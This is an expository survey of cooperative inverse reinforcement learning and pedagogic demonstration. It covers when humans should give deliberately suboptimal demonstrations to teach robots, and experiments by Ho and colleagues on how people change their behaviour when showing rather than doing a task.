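Making two staples would earn the human the most reward during the demonstration. A different demonstration earns 0.02 less, but it leads the robot to make a batch worth 4.10 more to the human. The robot makes the right batch even though it wrongly takes θ to be exactly 0.5.

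The same comparison works for any θ. As Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, sets it out, the human is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. Those are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. One of each is at least as good as two staples when

51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which gives θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446

and at least as good as two paperclips when

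51 ≥ 92θ, which gives θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554

Between those limits, the human should make one of each. Just below the lower limit, from 4/9 (0.444) to 41/92 (0.446), the robot would still do slightly better making 50 of each, but the gain is smaller than the reward the human would give up by making one of each to signal this.

The robot has no reason to change its replies once the human behaves this way. Two staples now indicate that θ is below 0.446, with a mean of 0.223, and 90 staples are still the best reply. One of each now indicates that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, with a mean of 0.5 as before. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's.

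The gain is modest, though. If every θ is equally likely, the range covers 11% of cases, and the human and robot together earn an average reward of 69 with optimal demonstrations and 69.27 with the better policy. Here, teaching helps people who are close to indifferent, and they gain at most about 5.

### What the theorem proves

The example is enough to prove a theorem. Write πᴱ for the policy of an optimal demonstrator and br for "best response to". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that there are apprenticeship games in which

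br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

The inner br is the IRL robot and the outer one is the human's best reply to it. The proof rests on four premises:

1. The human knows θ and the robot does not.
2. The robot acts after the demonstration, and its reward counts for the human exactly as the human's own does.
3. The robot takes the demonstration to be optimal and acts on its mean estimate.
4. The human can predict the robot's reply to each demonstration and chooses the one with the highest total.

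The optimal demonstrator and the IRL robot may not be a stable pair. The robot responds as well as it can to that demonstrator, but the demonstrator might do better with that robot by demonstrating differently.

The theorem shows only that such games exist, not that suboptimal teaching is usually better. Even in the office-supply game, an optimal demonstration is best for 89% of preferences. A small change to the game can remove the effect. If the robot could make only 44 of each item, a mixed batch would never be its best choice, because 90 of the preferred item are always worth at least 45, so nobody would have a reason to ask for a mixed batch.

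Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell designers to expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly over ones that earn the most reward. This prediction about people goes beyond the proof and needs to be tested in experiments with people.

### Choosing an instructive demonstration

In the office-supply game the human can check every option. On a map with thousands of possible paths that is impractical, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an approximate rule for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A learner that matches feature totals will try to reproduce whatever totals it sees. The demonstrator should therefore show a path whose totals resemble those the learner associates with the true θ, without giving up too much reward on the way:

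choose the path τ that maximises φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists the feature totals of the path, so φ(τ) · θ is its reward. The vector φ_θ lists the totals the learner would expect, on average, from someone with reward θ. The number η sets how much task reward the demonstrator will give up for a closer match between φ(τ) and φ_θ, and η = 0 gives the optimal demonstration.

In a simple example, a map has two hills. A step on hill A is worth 1, a step on hill B is worth 0.8, and walking between them is assumed to take no time. In ten steps, the optimal demonstration stays on A and earns 10, but it gives the learner no sign that B is good too. The learner expects a noisy walker with these preferences to spend six steps on A and four on B, and copying that split would earn 9.2. With η = 0.05, the rule gives seven steps on A and three on B, which earns 9.4 and still shows the learner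 that B is good.

The demonstrator wants to reduce the learner's regret, but computing regret for every path would take too long, so the demonstrator uses the squared distance as a stand-in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in 2016 on a simulated grid. The demonstrator steered from the middle of the map for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. Rewards came from either 3 or 10 smooth bumps, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL. For each number of features, they drew 500 reward functions and gave the robot both an optimal and an instructive demonstration of every one. The thesis reports the averages:

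| Features | Demonstration | Robot's regret | Distance from true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Optimal | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Optimal | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

The instructive demonstrations removed nearly all of the regret with three features and about three quarters of it with ten. Yet with ten features the inferred rewards were hardly closer to the true ones, so a robot can evidently learn where to go without learning the reward function well. In the example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the optimal demonstrator goes straight to the highest peak and stays there, while the instructive one visits both high-reward areas.

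This table reports only the robot's regret and leaves out the reward the demonstrator gave up while teaching. The experiment therefore shows that the robot learned more, but not how much the pair gained overall. In addition, the demonstrator was a program with access to the true weights and the learner's method.

A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. If it expects random behaviour, it predicts the same feature totals for every reward function, so it can learn nothing from any path. If it expects perfection, it predicts the same path for very different reward functions. On the map with two hills, such a robot predicts ten steps on A whether B is worth 0.8 or 0.1, so the demonstrator cannot signal the difference. A robot that expects some noise might predict six steps on A and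 four on B if B is worth 0.8, and nine and one if B is worth 0.1, so the demonstrator can choose the split that matches B's value.

The robot models the demonstrator's behaviour as noisy, but the demonstrator chooses every step on purpose and exploits this allowance for imperfection.

### When the sacrifice isn't worth it

If the robot never acts, nothing repays the cost of teaching, and the human with θ = 0.49 should make two staples for 1.02. The office-supply game can also cover the cases in between. Let k be the chance that anyone ever switches the robot on. One of each is then better than two staples when

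θ ≥ (1 + 40k) / (2 + 90k)

With k = 1 the limit is 41/92 again. It rises to 0.483 with k = 0.01 and to 0.5 with k = 0, which leaves no range of θ where the sacrifice is worthwhile. At θ = 0.49 the sacrifice is worthwhile as long as the chance of deployment is at least about 1 in 205. Increasing the reward lost in the demonstration also raises the limit. With k = 1, it would be 0.483 if the human's own output mattered 100 times as much. The choice therefore depends on how much reward the human gives up relative to how much work the robot still has to do. The original example strongly favours the sacrifice because the robot makes up to 50 times as much as its teacher.

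The reward function leaves out some of the effort a person puts into teaching a robot. To teach an IRL robot well, the person has to think about how it learns as well as about the task, and Osa and colleagues suggest that a nearly optimal demonstration could be easier to give in complicated robotic experiments. The person also has to work out what they want. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell argued that because this takes effort, even the best human–robot solution may leave the robot with incomplete information about the person's goals.

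Teaching can be worth the lost reward even without a separate deployment phase for the robot. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) describes a kitchen where a human and a robot each prepare one ingredient per round. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot starts with meat, which both need. A human who cooks as if alone may well prepare bread or meat next, and then the robot can't tell which meal the human wants. In the paper's computed solution, the human prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich.

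Waiting would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but it doesn't delay the pair, because two cooks need two rounds to prepare three ingredients anyway. Preparing bread would also have worked if the robot knew that the human always starts soup with tomatoes, a solution Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes. With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal CIRL pairs always made the right meal, while pairs in which the human cooked as if alone and the robot used IRL failed up to half the time.

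Sometimes a person can teach without even a nominal sacrifice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which two blocks are already stacked, the human adds a third, and the robot adds the last. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape, to which the robot initially assigns probability b. A block at the side suits both shapes, so seeing the human place one there raises a literal robot's probability only to 2b/(1 + b). If b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, and the robot finishes the wrong shape however rational it believes the human to be. Placing the block on top instead would only strengthen the robot's belief in the wrong shape.

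People who want the second shape can fix this by always starting on top, which loses them nothing. The robot can then take a block at the side to mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning gives the best possible result whenever every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward. This requires the robot to expect teaching. Giving up reward therefore makes sense where no equally good action conveys the information.

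### When the human misjudges the learner

The theorem's fourth premise is hard to meet, because people rarely know what a learner assumes. Suppose the office-supply robot assumes a very noisy demonstrator, Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.3. One small demonstration then hardly changes its belief. After seeing two staples, its mean estimate of θ is about 0.45, and it makes 50 of each item, as it would after any demonstration. A human with θ = 0.49 who makes one of each therefore gives up 0.02 of reward without changing what the robot does. The loss is small here, but the same misjudgement could lead someone to give up much more.

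Malik and colleagues tested mismatches of this kind in the kitchen game, with three ingredients and four recipes. They varied whether the human taught or cooked as if alone, whether the human was rational or Boltzmann-rational, and which of the two the robot expected. Averaged over these robots, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even if the human was Boltzmann-rational. When the human did not teach, they made the right meal about 70% of the time with a rational human and 40% with a Boltzmann-rational one. Teaching therefore helped in this game even though some of the robots had misjudged how rational the human was. Hadfield-Menell attributes this robustness to the fact that the human's signals also had to advance the meal.

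Signals unconnected to the task are much more fragile. Suppose the person cannot reach the gravel during the demonstration but can go round the lawn to the left or the right, and both ways are equally short. The two players could agree that left means harmless gravel and right means costly gravel, and the robot would then always choose the best route to the garage. But if the person picks a side at random and the robot ignores it, the robot takes the paving and loses 3 whenever gravel is harmless, or 1.5 on average. Neither player can improve on this alone, because the robot can learn nothing from a random choice and the person has no reason to prefer a side when the robot ignores it. Hadfield-Menell uses a similar example involving lava to prove that two policies can be best responses to each other and still fall short of the best pair.

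The opposite code would work just as well, so the person and the robot might use different codes. If they do, the robot loses 3 when gravel is harmless and 6 when it isn't, an average of 4.5, which is three times the average loss with no code. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell described a person who ignores the goal of a maze and uses moves through it to spell out a reward function in binary. This can convey almost unlimited information, but if the codes don't match, there is no limit to how badly the robot may do. Plain demonstration conveys less, but it relies only on people doing roughly what they want, and their worst mistakes tend to be rare.

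The detour onto the gravel lies between these extremes. It needs no agreed code, because the robot in that example was a literal learner and still drew the right conclusion. A person who hates gravel would lose 5 units of reward by taking the same detour, which makes it believable evidence. Giving up reward is therefore part of what makes this demonstration informative.

### Why exact solutions stay expensive

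Finding the best pair of policies for two players with different information is extremely hard in general, because each has to keep track of what the other might believe. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single imaginary coordinator that doesn't know θ can solve the game. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that lists one action for every possible θ, and the human takes the action listed for the true θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. The best policies therefore need to depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, not on the rest of the history.

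The difficulty moves into the number of rules. With |Aᴴ| human actions, |Aᴿ| robot actions and |Θ| possible values of θ, the coordinator has

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

choices at every step. In a kitchen with three ingredients and the option to wait, that makes 64 choices for two recipes and 16,384 for six.

Malik and colleagues removed this factor in 2018. Each plan for the robot specifies how it would respond to each human action, so their algorithm can work out the best human action for each θ directly, without searching through the rules. With two ingredients and three recipes, the solution time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one handled six in a third of a second. The new method also allows for a human who makes Boltzmann-type errors. Planning over beliefs still takes a lot of computation, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe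 exact solutions as intractable in general for a robot that must respond in real time.

Later work has handled larger games by giving up exact solutions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies had solved games with about ten reward parameters or fewer, and it applies methods for large games to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ reward parameters.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the human's preference may change every round. In each round, the assistant sees the human's action, responds, and then sees the reward. The paper gives efficient algorithms that approach at least 1 − 1/e of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, the same fraction as in the guarantee for greedily chosen demonstrations. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share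 unless RP = NP, which would mean that a large class of problems believed to be hard have fast randomised algorithms.

They treat coordination as a separate problem because the two players learn independently. Their human algorithm rarely changes its policy, to give the assistant time to adapt. The pair learns faster if both sides agree on a code for announcing changes in advance. The guarantee holds only if the human follows the algorithm too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced the same limit in 2016, because their coordinator computes a policy for each player but an engineer can program only the robot.

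## How people's demonstrations change when they mean to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected experienced users to teach, but tested only a simulated demonstrator. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) used human participants to study the closely related question of whether people act differently when someone is supposed to learn from watching them.

Someone who is doing a task acts only to complete it well, and so gives an optimal demonstration or a noisy attempt at one. Someone who is showing the task gives a pedagogic demonstration, acting so that an observer learns what is good and bad in it. For example, a cook making dinner washes their hands after handling raw chicken. If a beginner is watching, the cook might make sure the beginner sees this, so that they learn that raw meat must not touch the other food.

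### A model of showing

Ho and colleagues build their model in three layers. At the bottom is a person who is only doing the task, whom they treat as Boltzmann-rational. Above that is an observer who assumes exactly this and applies Bayes' rule, like the literal learner of Bayesian IRL. At the top is a teacher who works out what the observer would conclude from each possible path, and who favours the paths that would leave the observer most confident in the true reward function R:

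P_showing(path | R) = P_observing(R | path)^α / Σ P_observing(R | path′)^α, summing over every path′ the teacher considers

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors the most convincing path. At α = 0, every path is equally likely. At α = 1, the teacher picks each path in proportion to the observer's confidence, and as α grows, the teacher becomes almost certain to pick the most convincing one.

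The formula comes from research on teaching concepts by example. Good examples have to fit the right concept and also rule out the wrong ones. Someone teaching "even numbers" could give 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. Both sets are correct, but the first might leave a beginner thinking the concept is "the number 2".

The same thing happens on a grid with two rows of three squares. A walker starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is either X, at the top left, or Y, at the top right. Two paths reach X in two steps. The outer path goes left then up, and the inner path goes up then left. Both are optimal, but the inner path starts with a step that someone heading for Y might also take.

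Suppose the observer expects the walker to move in a random direction on 20% of steps and otherwise take the best step, choosing evenly if two are equally good.

| Path | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer: left, then up | 38.25% | 0.25% | 99.4% |
| Inner: up, then left | 38.25% | 2.25% | 94.4% |

Someone doing the task has no reason to prefer either path. A teacher with α = 20 takes the outer one 73% of the time. With α = 1 the preference almost disappears (50% outer, 47% inner), and the teacher walks to the wrong goal the other 3% of the time. The proof in Ho and colleagues requires only that a person heading for X is at least as likely to take the outer path as the inner one, and that a person heading for Y is more likely to stray to X along the inner path than the outer one.

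The model predicts which paths people will use to teach, but not how much reward they would give up to do so, because the teacher's formula has no term for the reward collected along the way. To exclude absurd paths, the model considers only those that are below a maximum length and that a person doing the task might conceivably take.

### Three goals and three colours

In their first experiment, in 2016, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and lost one person's data. Everyone moved around a grid with three possible goals. People in the doing group learned where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. People in the showing group also learned where it was, but they were asked to show a partner, and their bonus depended on how well the partner would do after seeing their moves.

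For two of the goals, one route was clearer than the others, according to the model. One of these goals lay above and to the right of the start. Going up first was clearer because a walker who went right first initially seemed to be heading for a different goal. Each goal came up three times. On average, people who were showing took the clearer route on 1.82 of the three rounds, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing the task.

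People who were showing also behaved differently from the others with the third goal, where the model predicts no difference. They changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 out of three rounds with this goal, compared with 0.26 for the others. Ho and colleagues suggest that they did this to look as if they were moving straight at the goal, which was impossible because the grid didn't allow diagonal moves. If so, people had ideas about what an observer would notice that the model doesn't include.

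It is also unclear how much these choices taught anyone. A person who walks into the goal has already revealed where it is, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. In a published review of *Showing versus doing* (2016), a conference reviewer asked whether partners did any better after watching the clearer paths, which the experiment doesn't establish.

The second experiment is more useful because the learner had to learn something that would carry over to a new grid. If the learner only has to repeat the same task in the same place, the teacher can do it well and let the learner copy the moves. The grid in this experiment had a yellow goal, white tiles that were always safe, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of these three colours was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions.

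Sixty people took part, and the analysis included 58, with 29 in each group. They first played through all eight reward functions as learners, finding out which colours were dangerous and then using that knowledge on a different grid. Then everyone was told which colours were safe in each round. The doing group just played. The showing group also earned points for playing, but expected another person to watch them and apply what they learned from watching to a separate grid. The observer's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus.

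People doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people showing it wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours.

| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
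| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Entropy is zero if a person visits only one colour and rises as visits spread more evenly across several colours. The first two differences are modest. The difference in returns is large, but a few people may account for much of it, because some paths were longer than 25 steps.

Seemingly pointless steps back and forth work on a literal learner because it treats each step as new evidence. Suppose a walker with β = 0.5 can step on an orange tile or an equally convenient white one. If orange is safe, the walker chooses it half the time, and if it carries a penalty of 2, about 27% of the time. A learner who starts at even odds puts the probability that orange is safe at 65% after one step onto orange, 78% after two and 87% after three.

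Ho and colleagues gave the demonstrations to maximum-likelihood IRL to test whether an ordinary algorithm would benefit. This algorithm searches for the feature weights that make the observed actions most probable, and it does not account for teaching. Even so, its weights were closer to the true ones when it learned from people who were showing than from people who were doing the task. Milli and Dragan later reanalysed these data to ask what a learner should assume about its teacher.

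It probably helped that Ho and colleagues did not let the algorithm give any tile except the goal a positive reward. Without this restriction, a learner could infer from the circling that the person enjoys orange tiles, and might then seek them out. A robot in a kitchen would not usually have advance information about which things can only be neutral or bad.

### Did the teachers give anything up?

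The two groups in the coloured-tile experiment did not differ detectably in the total reward they won (p = 0.80). This isn't surprising, because there was no penalty for extra steps. Someone could cross the same safe orange tile ten times and still collect the full reward at the goal. For this reason, a reviewer of the submitted draft of *Showing versus doing* objected to calling such paths suboptimal.

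The reviewer was right, at least about the points. People in this experiment mostly chose among equally good paths, whereas the detour onto the gravel drive was worse than the direct route.

The loops did take extra time, though. People who were only doing the task took short routes even though long ones would have earned the same, so they evidently preferred to finish quickly. People who were showing the task gave up that speed. If the true reward function includes the person's time, the loops were deliberately suboptimal after all. But the time lost on a grid with a few dozen squares is very small, and we can't tell from the experiment whether people would also accept a worse meal or a damaged parcel to teach a robot something.

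Another explanation is that people simply behaved more randomly when trying to teach, which would also lead them to visit more colours and return to more tiles. Ho and colleagues checked this by fitting the ordinary planning model with as much noise as it needed. The teaching model still described the showing group better, while the ordinary model described the doing group better.

### Planning to change what someone believes

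The 2016 model has trouble with long loops because it has to list every path in advance and cap their length. It also cannot weigh the points a person loses against what the observer gains. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with a model that plans one step at a time, and *Communication in action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2021) developed that model into a more general account.

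The account distinguishes two kinds of planning. Instrumental planning aims to change the world, for example by reaching the goal or tying a shoe. Belief-directed planning also aims to change what an observer thinks. A parent showing a child how to tie a shoe wants both to get the shoe tied and to teach the child, and may have to trade one aim against the other.

An instrumental planner needs to keep track only of where they are. A belief-directed planner keeps track of their position s and also of the observer's belief b, a probability for each possible world w. For each action they consider, they predict where they will end up and how a literal observer would update after seeing it. The reward for a step is then

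R(s, a, s′) + κ [b′(w) − b(w)]

The first term is the ordinary task reward. The second is the rise in the observer's belief in the true world w, multiplied by κ, which says how much the demonstrator cares about being understood. (This is the symbol from 2018.) The value of an action includes everything that can follow from it:

Q(s, b, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × {R(s, a, s′) + κ [b′(w) − b(w)] + γ max Q(s′, b′, a′)}

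where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, b′ is the observer's belief after seeing the action and its result, and the maximum is over the next action a′. With κ = 0 the belief makes no difference and the formula gives ordinary instrumental planning.

The detour onto the gravel loses the person 2 units of reward and raises the robot's belief that gravel is harmless from 0.5 to 0.78. Ignoring discounting, the detour is worthwhile if κ × 0.28 is more than 2, so κ must be above about 7. The changes in belief add up to the difference between the last belief and the first, so a loop is worthwhile only if the observer ends up more confident than they would have been without it.

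In CIRL, the value of teaching follows from the game, whereas in the belief-directed model it depends on κ, a free parameter that has to be estimated from behaviour. The estimate therefore describes how strongly people seem to want to inform someone, but not whether informing them was worth the reward given up.

Ho and colleagues fitted the new model to the 2016 coloured-tile data. It explained the showing group's behaviour significantly better than instrumental planning did for seven of the eight reward functions, but the doing group's for only one. The first experiment in the 2021 paper tests the theory more thoroughly, but it uses the same 58 demonstrators, so it is not an independent experiment. In that analysis, instrumental planning adequately explained the doing group's behaviour (p = 0.15) but clearly not the showing group's (p < 10⁻³⁹). The estimated weight on informing the observer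 averaged 5.3 in the showing group and 2.6 in the doing group.

The model also estimates separately how noisy a person's own choices are and how noisy a demonstrator the person seems to think the observer expects. In the showing group, these two temperatures (higher means noisier) averaged 0.22 and 1.64, respectively. People chose their moves carefully, but as if the observer expected a much noisier demonstrator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulated teacher took advantage of the same gap.

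### What human observers learned

A demonstration can be instructive according to a model without teaching a person anything, so Ho and colleagues showed the 464 demonstrations from the main part of the experiment, produced by 58 demonstrators, to new online participants. Each participant watched one demonstration, judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Half of them read that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. Two people saw each combination of demonstration and instruction, for a total of 1,856 observers.

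Watching a demonstrator who was showing the task, rather than just doing it, multiplied an observer's odds of judging correctly by 1.5. That would raise someone from 75% correct to about 82%. Knowing that the demonstrator was trying to teach multiplied the odds by only 1.14, which would raise the same person from 75% to about 77%.

Observers' confidence rose by 3.3 points when the demonstrator had been showing and by 3.6 points when the observer had read that the demonstration was a lesson. The instruction therefore raised confidence at least as much as the better demonstrations did, but it improved accuracy much less. People who believe they are being taught may become more confident without becoming much more accurate.

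Here too, the set-up favoured the teachers. They knew exactly which colours were safe and that the observer had to decide whether each of three colours was safe or dangerous, and they had just done the learning themselves eight times. A person who teaches a household robot has usually never been in the learner's position and may not know which possibilities the robot is considering. The participants also did not find out whether their demonstrations had worked, and their bonus was calculated as if the partner had done as well as possible.

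### Risky jumps

The last pair of experiments, reported in 2021, comes closer to deliberately suboptimal demonstration because participants lost points for each step and each mistake. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how people convey a fact about how the world works, rather than about what is good in it.

Players earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Stepping off a green "jumper" tile could carry the player two squares instead of one, over whatever lay in between. This happened three times out of four in rounds with strong jumpers and one time in four in rounds with weak ones.

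Eighty people practised on 16 grids. Then 39 of them simply played, while 41 played and tried to show a partner whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Everyone played eight grids twice, once with each kind of jumper. The showing group also won 50 points if the partner answered correctly and lost 50 if not, which gave them a strong incentive to teach. Because a right answer was worth 100 points more than a wrong one, an extra step raised their expected score if it raised the partner's chance of being right by more than one percentage point.

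The simplest way to teach someone about the jumpers is to use them repeatedly and let the observer count how often they work. A more interesting way is to try to jump over a red tile. Suppose the only alternative is a detour that takes 4 extra steps. With strong jumpers, the player lands on red a quarter of the time and loses an average of 2.5 points per jump, so jumping is better. With weak jumpers, the average loss is 7.5 points, so the detour is better.

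An observer who considers only the outcome would take a failed jump as evidence of weak jumpers. Starting from even odds, their belief in strong jumpers would fall to 25%. An observer who also considers why the player jumped would reason that a player with weak jumpers would probably have walked round. If that observer expects a Boltzmann-rational player with β = 0.5, the decision to jump is 4.6 times as likely with strong jumpers as with weak ones. The failure is three times as likely with weak jumpers, so the observer's belief in strong jumpers still ends at about 60%. After a successful jump, it would be 93%.

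Ho and colleagues used this to find out what kind of observer people have in mind. They simulated two teachers, one planning for an observer that infers intentions and the other for an observer that learns only from outcomes. Both jump more often than someone who is just playing, but only the first takes more risky jumps. Like the first simulated teacher, people who were showing jumped more often than people who were just playing, by 0.71 jumps per round, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. Apparently they expected the observer to understand what they were trying to do, even when it didn't work.

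The model is still far from a complete description. For people who were only playing, belief-directed planning also fitted significantly better than instrumental planning, although the improvement was much smaller than in the showing group. This suggests the model is flexible enough to fit some behaviour unrelated to teaching. It also treated 18% of moves as purely random in the showing group, against 3% in the other group. Some of these moves may reflect confusion, and some may be teaching of a kind the model cannot capture.

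In the matching observer experiment, 320 new participants each watched one person play all 16 rounds and judged in each round whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Demonstrations from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.3. Reading that the partner was trying to teach made no difference this time (p = 0.90), and neither factor affected observers' confidence. Ho and colleagues note that observers had only two possibilities to choose between, compared with eight before, so the demonstrations may have left less for them to work out.

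### Teaching infants

Adults exaggerate their actions when demonstrating them to infants, a style usually called motionese, by analogy with the "motherese" of baby talk. In a 2002 study by Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn, described in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, mothers demonstrated five unfamiliar objects either to their own infants or to another adult. With infants they moved closer and showed more enthusiasm. *Audience-Contingent Variation in Action Demonstrations for Humans and Computers* (Herberg, Saylor and colleagues, 2008) adds that the mothers' movements were larger, simpler and more repetitive. *InCHORRRuS*, a review of how adults communicate with infants, also lists slower movements and longer pauses between actions.

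Parents demonstrating to infants don't stack blocks in the quickest way, and *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration* calls it counterintuitive that they perform a different version of the action from the one the infant should learn. The likely explanation is that this helps infants pay attention. Both 6- to 8-month-olds and 11- to 13-month-olds preferred to watch actions performed this way.

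Ho and colleagues also apply their theory to earlier experiments on what children infer. In a 2013 study by Király, Csibra and Gergely, an adult switched on a light by touching it with their head, with their hands either free or busy holding a blanket. If the adult had first caught the infant's attention and called their name, infants copied the head touch more often when the adult's hands had been free. Without that introduction, whether the hands were free made no clear difference. On the belief-directed account, using the head when both hands are free looks like an odd mistake unless the observer realises that the adult is trying to show them something. The model reproduces this pattern, but Ho and colleagues built it after the results were known, so the fit is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

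Exaggeration and repetition may not require planning about the observer's beliefs. *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* reports that mothers cleaning their teeth with strands of hair paused more, repeated the action more often and kept it up for longer when their infants were nearby. It would take much more evidence to show that macaques work out what their infants will conclude. A person who repeats a movement for a robot could likewise be following a habit that usually helps learners, without any idea of how the robot learns. The risky jumps are harder to explain this way because they make sense only if the observer thinks about the player's reasons.

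### When the learner is a machine

In all of Ho and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrators believed they were teaching another person, so the IRL algorithm that learned from the coloured tiles was using demonstrations meant for humans. The experiments don't show whether people would teach a machine the same way. Vollmer, Lohan and colleagues (2009) observe in *People modify their tutoring behavior in robot-directed interaction for action learning* that robotics researchers have often assumed that people treat robots much like infants.

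In a 2008 study, Herberg and colleagues asked people to demonstrate sorting cards, tying a shoe and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle for an imagined audience shown in a picture: a computer, a toddler, or an adult who knew nothing of Western culture. People used more social signals for the toddler and the adult than for the computer. These signals included looking at the audience, pointing, smiling, repeating a step and deliberately doing something wrong to show what not to do. For the computer, people made wider movements and separated them more sharply with pauses.

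So people seem to adapt to a machine by making their movements easier to see rather than their purposes easier to infer. This would be the wrong adjustment for an IRL learner, which already has an exact record of the person's movements and has to infer their purpose. The evidence is indirect, since the computer was only a picture and people's ideas about computers have changed a great deal since 2008. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people would make the risky jumps and detours as often if their partner were a robot.

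Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots show us how to teach them*, found that a robot's feedback influenced how people demonstrated movements to it. The grid experiments leave out this feedback. Someone who saw a robot drive over the wrong tile might quickly come up with a better demonstration, or might give up on an approach that was about to work.

Grids are useful because researchers can calculate the best demonstration and compare it with what a person does. A robot arm has far too many possible movements for that, and the person may not be able to carry out the ideal one anyway. Ho and Griffiths (2021) write in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that engineers often ask them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to plug into a control system, but that no such model exists.

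Whether a demonstration helps also depends on how the machine learns. The variety that helped observers identify safe colours could hinder a robot that learns movements directly. In simulations for *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), every demonstration completed the task, but variation in the path, timing or angle of contact reduced the robot's success rate by an average of 70 percentage points.

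## Whether the learner should assume it is being taught

When someone walks through the yard, the robot usually can't tell whether they are trying to show it something or just want to get to the kitchen. The same walk can mean different things in the two cases.

A literal learner scores each candidate reward function by how probable the demonstrated behaviour would be if the demonstrator were acting on that reward function without trying to teach it. A pragmatic learner instead scores each candidate by how probable the behaviour would be if the demonstrator were trying to teach that reward function to a literal learner.

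Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difference with a person who can reach a goal over grass or along pavement, where both routes are equally good if grass is allowed. The robot knows that pavement is always fine, and starts at even odds on whether grass is. Someone who is allowed on the grass and is only doing the task takes each route half the time, while someone who isn't allowed on it always takes the pavement. A literal learner that sees the person on the pavement therefore gives "grass forbidden" a probability of

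(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

A teacher who was allowed on the grass would always walk on it, to show the learner that it is allowed. A pragmatic learner therefore changes the probability that a permitted walker takes the pavement from 0.5 to 0. When it sees someone on the pavement, it concludes with probability 1 that grass is forbidden. This certainty is justified if the person was teaching. If the person was only doing the task, the learner will be certain and wrong in half of the cases where grass is allowed.

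Both learners have the same best guess, so the difference matters only when the robot acts on its confidence. Suppose it then makes a trip of its own, on which crossing the grass is worth 5 more than the pavement if grass is allowed and 2 less if it is forbidden. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal learner expects to gain 5 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 1/3 by crossing, so it crosses. The pragmatic learner stays on the pavement. If grass is allowed half the time, their average gains over a robot that never crosses are:

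| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Person is only doing the task | 1.5 | 1.25 |

### The case for expecting a teacher

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built a pragmatic robot for the cooperative game CIRL. Their human is Boltzmann-rational, but takes the robot's belief b into account:

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

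Q is the reward the human and robot can expect if the human takes action aᴴ, including the effect of that action on what the robot believes and does next. The robot uses the same formula for the likelihood when it updates its belief. The value of an action depends on what the robot will infer from it, and that inference depends on how valuable the action would be under each θ. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, looking for action values and inferences that are consistent with each other.

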